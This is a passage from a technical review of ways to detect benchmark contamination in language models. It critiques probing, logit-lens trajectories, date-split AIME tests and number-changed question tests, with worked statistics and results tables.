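where $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy on the suspect and reference sets at layer $\ell$, $b_\ell$ is its accuracy on the placebo groups, and $w_\ell$ is the weight. Take a four-layer model and weights that amount to the average of the last two layers minus the average of the first two. If the probe's accuracies are 55%, 57%, 62% and 62%, the contrast is 6 points. If the placebo gives 54%, 56%, 59% and 59%, ordinary text differences explain 4 of those points, and $T$ is 2. In the simulations where the uncorrected test had raised false alarms 72% of the time, this correction brought the rate down to 5%.

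A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce so large a value. It shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" among the items, retrains the probes and recalculates $T$, many times over. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

With 999 shuffles, of which 49 match or exceed the real value, $p$ is 0.05. Retraining the probe after each shuffle allows for the accidental patterns it can find in any labelling. Braun chose a type of linear classifier for which each retraining takes a single matrix multiplication. On a typical problem, 2,000 shuffles then take 2.4 seconds instead of nearly two hours.

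### Results on real models

Braun first applied the method to two Pythia models. On WikiMIA, a classifier with no access to either model told the two sets apart with an accuracy of about 86%, so Braun issued no verdict, even though the probes gave significant results. In the placebo profiles, accuracy varied across the layers by 29.1 percentage points in the smaller model and 12.6 in the larger one. It peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. Both placebo groups consisted of unseen texts, so memory of the items cannot have caused the peak. The variation was more than twice as large in the smaller model on the same texts, so a baseline measured on one model may not suit another.

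On text from the Pile, the blind classifier performed at chance, the placebo profiles varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points, and all four tests were negative. Braun takes this as a sign that the method behaves well. It did avoid false alarms, but the p-values were 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00. A well-calibrated test should give values spread between 0 and 1 when there is nothing to find. Consistently high values suggest that the correction subtracts too much when the sets are already well matched, which would make the test likely to miss a weak signal.

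The most demanding test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had mixed a random subset of questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, into its training data. They also released the questions they had left out. Because the split was random, the two sets of questions differed only by chance. Braun tested versions of the model that had seen the included questions 7 or 50 times, with the probe reading either the whole record or only the question.

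| Times seen | Text the probe read | p with a fixed baseline | p allowing for the baseline's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Whole record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Whole record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result looked like a detection, at p = 0.0075, but it was for the model with fewer exposures, and a probe that detects memory should respond more strongly to the model with more. The cause was the placebo baseline, which depends on a random split of the reference set, although the permutation test had treated it as fixed. When Braun repeated the split eight times, the baseline's effect on $T$ varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as $T$ did under shuffling.

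The baseline's variation is enough to remove the detection. If shuffling produces a standard deviation of 1 and the baseline adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1.31, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2}$, or about 1.65. A result that was 2.4 standard deviations from zero is then only about 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Braun's fuller calculation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

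The method did not confirm contamination anywhere, even in models that had certainly seen the items. For this benchmark and this model, a linear probe on the text of the items found no reliable change with depth attributable to exposure. The model may still have memorised the items, in a form that a linear probe cannot detect or at a position that was not probed. The effect may also have been too small to detect. In simulations, the method could reliably detect differences of one or two accuracy points, but uncertainty in the baseline would raise that minimum by roughly 60% to 90%. A negative result at 50 exposures therefore does not show how much the model had stored.

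### What applies to layer trajectories

Braun's negative results count very little against LogitTrace because they come from tests of linear probes, not logit lens trajectories. A linear probe relies on one direction that all the seen items share. If a model settles early on "7" for one memorised problem and on "3" for another, its vectors may move in quite different directions. LogitTrace's measures of how strongly the logit lens reading favours any one digit would be similar for the two problems, but a linear probe could miss the similarity.

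Braun's weights also favour differences that grow with depth. A signal concentrated in the early layers would lower $T$, and a signal equally strong in every layer would largely cancel out. The LaRA detector found such an even signal in a model derived from Qwen2.5-Math, where each third of the network was about equally useful.

The need for exchangeable sets carries over, because it concerns the items and not the method of reading the model. It matters especially here because of the hump in the WikiMIA profiles. If differences in text are easiest to read in the middle layers, a contaminated set and a clean one can differ most in those layers even if the model has memorised none of the items. Someone looking for early commitment could easily mistake this difference for a sign of memorisation.

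He and colleagues compared AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and MATH-500 problems with AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, so their sets differ in both date and source. A blind check for LogitTrace should test whether these sets can be told apart by the wording of the questions, and also by the first digits of the correct answers. A placebo test would train the LogitTrace classifier to separate two sources that the model had not seen, such as AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. If the classifier did this well, its success on contaminated problems might come from recognising sources. Because these sets are small, the researchers would have to repeat the test over many random splits and report how much the results varied.

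LogitTrace takes its reading before the answer, as Braun recommends, but for a trajectory this is not enough to rule out differences between datasets. Even if two sets match in wording, answers could settle earlier in one because it is easier. Only a comparison of difficulty, or random assignment, would rule that out.

### Competition problems split by date

Comparing a model's results on AIME problems from before and after its training ended can give a reasonable warning of contamination, but the two sets of problems are not a fair test for a detector. If training ended in 2024, the problems of earlier years may be in the model's data, while those of 2025 cannot be. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, found that many did better on AIME 2024 than their results on AIME 2025 would suggest, often by 10% to 20%.

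The wording may reveal the date, because competition authors often include the current year in a problem. This is a particular risk for LogitTrace, since "2025" in a question could make the digit 2 more prominent in the readings. The years may also differ in difficulty or in the mix of topics. Finally, not all the newer problems are new. *MathArena* found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems already online, and most of its matches were among the easier problems. If a detector flagged those 8, it would be unclear whether it had raised false alarms, detected real exposure or responded to how easy the problems were.

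The test would also have very few problems to work with. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that AIME 2025 consists of two exams of 15 problems each, held on 6 and 12 February 2025. With 30 seen and 30 unseen problems, the AUC of a detector that can't tell them apart has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence that a detector works. Using 900 older problems instead of 30 reduces the standard error only to 5.4 points, because there are still just 30 new ones. Braun's method also needs a reference set twice the size of the suspect set, which would limit the test to 15 old problems.

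An older model could serve as a control. If its training ended before February 2024, it saw neither the 2024 nor the 2025 problems in their official form, so any difference between its trajectories on the two sets must come mostly from their content. If a newer model showed the same difference, that would be no evidence of memory. A much larger difference would suggest memory but would not be conclusive, because Braun's two Pythia models gave very different profiles on the same texts.

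Random assignment would be better still. *USA* also describes a set of 33 problems from the HMMT competition of February 2026. Together with AIME 2025, this gives 63 problems that postdate models such as Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers could use them in Singh's design, training two copies of such a model on opposite random halves of the problems and their answers, with ordinary text mixed in. If the two copies then settled on an answer to the same problem at different layers, researchers could attribute the difference to exposure, at least for memories created by this kind of training.

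### A direction that separates reasoning tasks from recall tasks

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, approach the problem from the type of task. They gave four families of open models two groups of questions. The reasoning group included school mathematics problems, and the recall group included questions about facts, such as the capital of a country. For MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with both kinds of question, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question needed and divided the questions at 0.5. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions, both taken at the last token of the prompt:

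$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{recall}}$$

The resulting direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages, most clearly in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. A simple difference in format or language is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although reasoning questions may still share features such as numbers and equations.

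Hong and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They strengthened it by replacing the vector $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha r_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and removed it by subtracting the vector's component along $r_\ell$. They report that strengthening it during generation improved the models' performance on reasoning tasks. This is causal evidence that the direction influences how well a model reasons.

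Hong and colleagues label questions by what they normally require, not by whether the model saw them in training, so their comparison of task types is not evidence that the direction detects memorised problems. A GSM8K problem belongs to the reasoning group even if the model has stored its answer, and a question about an obscure capital belongs to the recall group even if the model has never seen the fact. The mathematics problems, where contamination matters most, all have the same label. The direction could distinguish a recalled answer from a calculated one only if the model processed a memorised mathematics problem like a factual question, which the comparison does not test.

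## Telling recall from silent reasoning by changing the question

Researchers can also test for recall by changing a number in a question so that its correct answer changes. A model that works out its answers should give the new answer, whereas a model that has stored the original answer may repeat it. The test uses only the model's output, so the result doesn't depend on how well a lens decodes the model's middle layers.

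The main purpose of changing the question is to distinguish recall from silent reasoning, which the model does inside the network without writing it out before it answers. Either can produce a correct answer straight after the question. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. A correct immediate answer is therefore weaker evidence of recall than it used to be.

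Rewording a question without changing its answer is a different test, and the result depends on the kind of memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats memorisation as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which should usually fail when the wording changes a lot. A memory that links the answer to the question's meaning should still produce the answer.

| How the model gets the answer | Reworded, same answer | Number changed, new answer |
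|---|---|---|
| Memory tied to the wording | Often fails | Repeats the old answer or fails |
| Memory tied to the meaning | Correct | Repeats the old answer or fails |
| Silent reasoning | Correct | Gives the new answer |

### A polygon with four and a half sides

An appendix to the LogitTrace paper by He and colleagues gives a model's replies to four versions of one question. The original asks for the smallest rotation that brings a regular pentagon back to its starting position, and the model answers 72 degrees. For a hexagon, it answers 60. Given only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", it answers 72 again. For a "regular 4.5-sided polygon", it answers 80.

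He and colleagues regard the reply to the keywords as a sign of direct recall, and the last reply as evidence of pattern matching. But the keywords still contain all the information needed to answer the question. And 80 is 360/4.5, so the model applied the general formula to a shape that is very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. If it had been repeating a stored answer to the pentagon question, the reply would have been 72.

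The formula may not apply here. Geometers use the fraction 9/2 for a nine-pointed star, but the smallest rotation that leaves that star unchanged is 40 degrees. Still, using a formula where it doesn't hold is a different failure from repeating a stored answer. The hexagon is a weaker test, because 60 is as familiar as 72 and the model could have stored both.

All four replies give the answer before the explanation, so the model produced 80 before it wrote out any division, at the same position where LogitTrace takes its readings. Comparing the layer trajectories for these prompts would show whether the 8 of "80" becomes the top prediction as early as the 7 of "72". If it does, an early 7 is no evidence that the model remembers the pentagon question.

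### Forcing an immediate answer

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, turn this idea into a contamination test called the Zero-CoT Probe. The probe makes the model answer without first writing out its working, or chain of thought (CoT). With open models, the researchers start the model's reply with "The final answer is", so that it can only fill in the answer. With closed models, they ask for the answer alone.

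They then compare the original questions with "cleaned" versions, which have new wording and new numbers of similar size but need the same steps. One original question describes a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book (160). The cleaned version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. The researchers generated these versions with an OpenAI model and kept a version only if two other models both judged its solution correct.

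The first test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, whose developers confirm training them on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Lan and colleagues also paraphrased the questions without changing the numbers, to imitate implicit contamination. They used GSM1K as a clean benchmark because it came out after both models' training data ended. The table gives accuracy without written working.

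| Model and benchmark | Cleaned | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 22.2% | 29.8% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 20.7% | 37.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 33.4% | 45.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 35.3% | 53.1% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 21.5% | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 22.0% | 23.5% | – |

The cleaned column roughly measures silent reasoning. Qwen solved 35.3% of the MATH questions with new numbers and 53.1% of the originals, so silent reasoning alone would account for about two thirds of its correct immediate answers to the originals. This share ranges from 56% to 74% across the four contaminated comparisons. So even when a model has certainly trained on a question, an immediate correct answer is often what we would expect without that training.

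Paraphrasing the questions reduced the advantage over the cleaned versions, but 57% to 71% of it remained. This suggests that much of the memory is tied to meaning, although the paraphrased questions also keep the original numbers, which may simply be easier because question writers tend to choose numbers that work out neatly. For example, changing the pentagon to a heptagon keeps the method but gives an answer of about 51.4 degrees, which is harder to produce in one step.

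On GSM1K questions, new numbers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.5 points and raised DeepSeek's by 5.5, so they did not make school maths problems consistently harder. This check is rough, because the percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 questions better than the 500 listed in the appendix. It is also weak evidence about MATH, where a solution can depend on a special choice of numbers.

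Lan and colleagues argue that the cleaned questions are as difficult as the originals because the gap disappears when the model may write out its working. Under that condition, Qwen solved 96.2% of the cleaned GSM8K questions and 95.8% of the originals. This supports their point that written reasoning hides memorisation, but it is weak evidence of equal difficulty. Almost every question is easy for the model when it can write out its working, and questions that are equally easy that way may still differ in difficulty without it.

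Their second experiment controls which problems the model has seen. They divided Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, into two halves of 2,172 problems each and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in one half, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. They did the same with Qwen3-8B and a mixture of science, business and finance questions. Without written working, Qwen2.5-Math solved 26.1% of the problems it had trained on and 17.5% of their cleaned versions. For the other half, the figures were 13.8% and 12.3%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 9.4 points on the trained half and 0.9 on the other.

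This is much better evidence than the first test gave, because both halves went through the same fine-tuned model. A general effect of the fine-tuning, or a penalty for new numbers, should have produced a similar gap in the untrained half. However, the Omni-MATH model scored five points higher on cleaned versions of the trained problems than on cleaned versions of the untrained ones, too large a difference to be chance in a random split of this size. Either the halves differed to begin with, or training on a problem also taught the model a method it could use with new numbers. In the second case, the probe would classify the benefit as silent reasoning.

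### Auditing models with unknown training data

Lan and colleagues convert the p-value $p$ of each comparison into a score called Contamination Confidence:

$$C = \frac{B}{B + 1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}$$

The formula for $B$ applies when $p$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. For larger values, $B$ is 1 and the score is 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 gives $B \approx 2.5$ and a score of 0.71. The researchers interpret the score as the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. However, $B$ is the greatest support for contamination that the p-value allows, so the score is an upper limit on that probability. The score cannot fall below 0.5, however strong the evidence that a benchmark is clean.

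OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 points higher on the original GSM8K test questions than on the cleaned versions, and 5.1 points higher on the original MATH-500 questions, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.98. For the newer GPT-5.1, the gaps were 1.2 and 2.0 points, and both confidence scores were about 0.55. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably filtered GPT-5.1's training data.

Their results for Qwen2.5-Math make this doubtful. Its accuracy gap on MATH-500 was only 1.6 points, with a confidence score of 0.52, even though its base version had recited the endings of more than half of those problems in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The contamination showed up only in the probabilities. On average, the model gave the first token of the correct answer a probability of 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the cleaned versions, with a confidence score above 0.998. The researchers had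 no such probabilities for GPT-5.1, so its low scores are compatible with similar contamination. GPT-5.1 also solved 53.7% of the cleaned GSM8K questions without visible working, so less of its accuracy on the originals needs to be explained by recall.

### One changed number in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, set out to measure silent reasoning and then had to rule out recall. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 models to reason in writing. The questions were 250 school problems based on GSM8K and the harder AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, all in 11 languages. The researchers cut off each model's written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. Their score for silent reasoning is

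$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is accuracy when the model sees a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of correct cases in which that part already contains the answer. If accuracy were 60% throughout and the answer were visible in a quarter of the correct cases, the score would be 0.45. For the smallest model in English, it was 0.38 on the school problems and 0.03 on AIME.

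Recall raises this score as much as silent reasoning does, because a remembered answer is also available before the model writes it. Liu and colleagues therefore edited the school problems that a model had answered correctly without written reasoning at least once in ten attempts. In one test, they changed one number and counted how often the model still gave the old answer. In the other, they paraphrased the question and counted correct answers. The English results follow.

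| Model size | Old answer after number change, without / with reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14B | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32B | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute them. It is plausible that they memorised some, but the figures overstate how often the old answer came from memory, because about 10% of the number changes left the correct answer unchanged and the old answer counted if it appeared in any of ten attempts. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the rate of old answers fell by 6 to 12 points, and that drop may be closer to the real contribution of memory.

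The evidence that the models recompute is weaker, because the researchers counted how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they got the new one right. A model that guessed at random would rarely give the old answer, so it would look like a good silent reasoner. Lan and colleagues did measure accuracy, on cleaned questions, and found 33.4% on GSM8K for a related Qwen model. A model may also have memorised the original question but fail to recognise the edited one, and then it would not repeat the old answer either.

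The paraphrase results can't distinguish recall from silent reasoning, since a memory tied to meaning survives paraphrasing. The failures don't show that a memory is tied to wording either. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. It could easily pass the selection on the first run and fail on the second, even with the question unchanged. Running the original questions again would show how many of the failures are due to chance.

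Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer's first token through the layers. Within each model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages, although the models did much better in English than in Swahili when given only part of their reasoning. The average depth at which an answer appears is therefore a poor guide to how readily the model can produce it.

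### Recall and calculation in the same answer

A model can combine recall and calculation, although the number test treats them as alternatives. The model may remember the formula 360/n and do the division, or remember that 12 × 80 is 960 and divide by 6. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a change to models' weights after which they kept 3% to 16% of their original performance on memorised text, 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. Arithmetic may therefore depend partly on the same components as memorised text, even when the model has never seen the particular problem.

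A model can also pass the test by recalling a stored method. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) corrupts a model's written reasoning and finds that the model can still reach the right final answer. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite GSM8K problems with new numbers and names but the same steps. This rules out a stored answer, but a solution method learned from the original problem would still work on the new one.

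Conversely, a model can keep giving the original answer after the question changes without having memorised it. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and finds that models still give the standard answer more often than chance would explain, which it attributes to memorised knowledge. But a model would also give the standard answer if it ignored the new rules and calculated in the usual way.

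A model may also be able to answer the same question by either memory or calculation, so the gap between original and cleaned questions understates how often it could have recalled the answer. On MATH, Qwen's gap was 18 points. If recall and silent reasoning succeed independently, recall would have to work on about 28% of the questions to produce that gap, because the model would have got some of them right without it.

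Layer readings could help with these mixed cases if researchers edited the question so that the first digit of the answer changed, for example from 160 to 270. On the edited question, a 1 would then indicate the old answer and a 2 the new one. Suppose the 1 leads in the middle layers and the 2 overtakes it before the output. If this happens only in a copy of the model that was trained on the original question, the early 1 is very probably a trace of the stored answer, even though the model calculates the new answer correctly.
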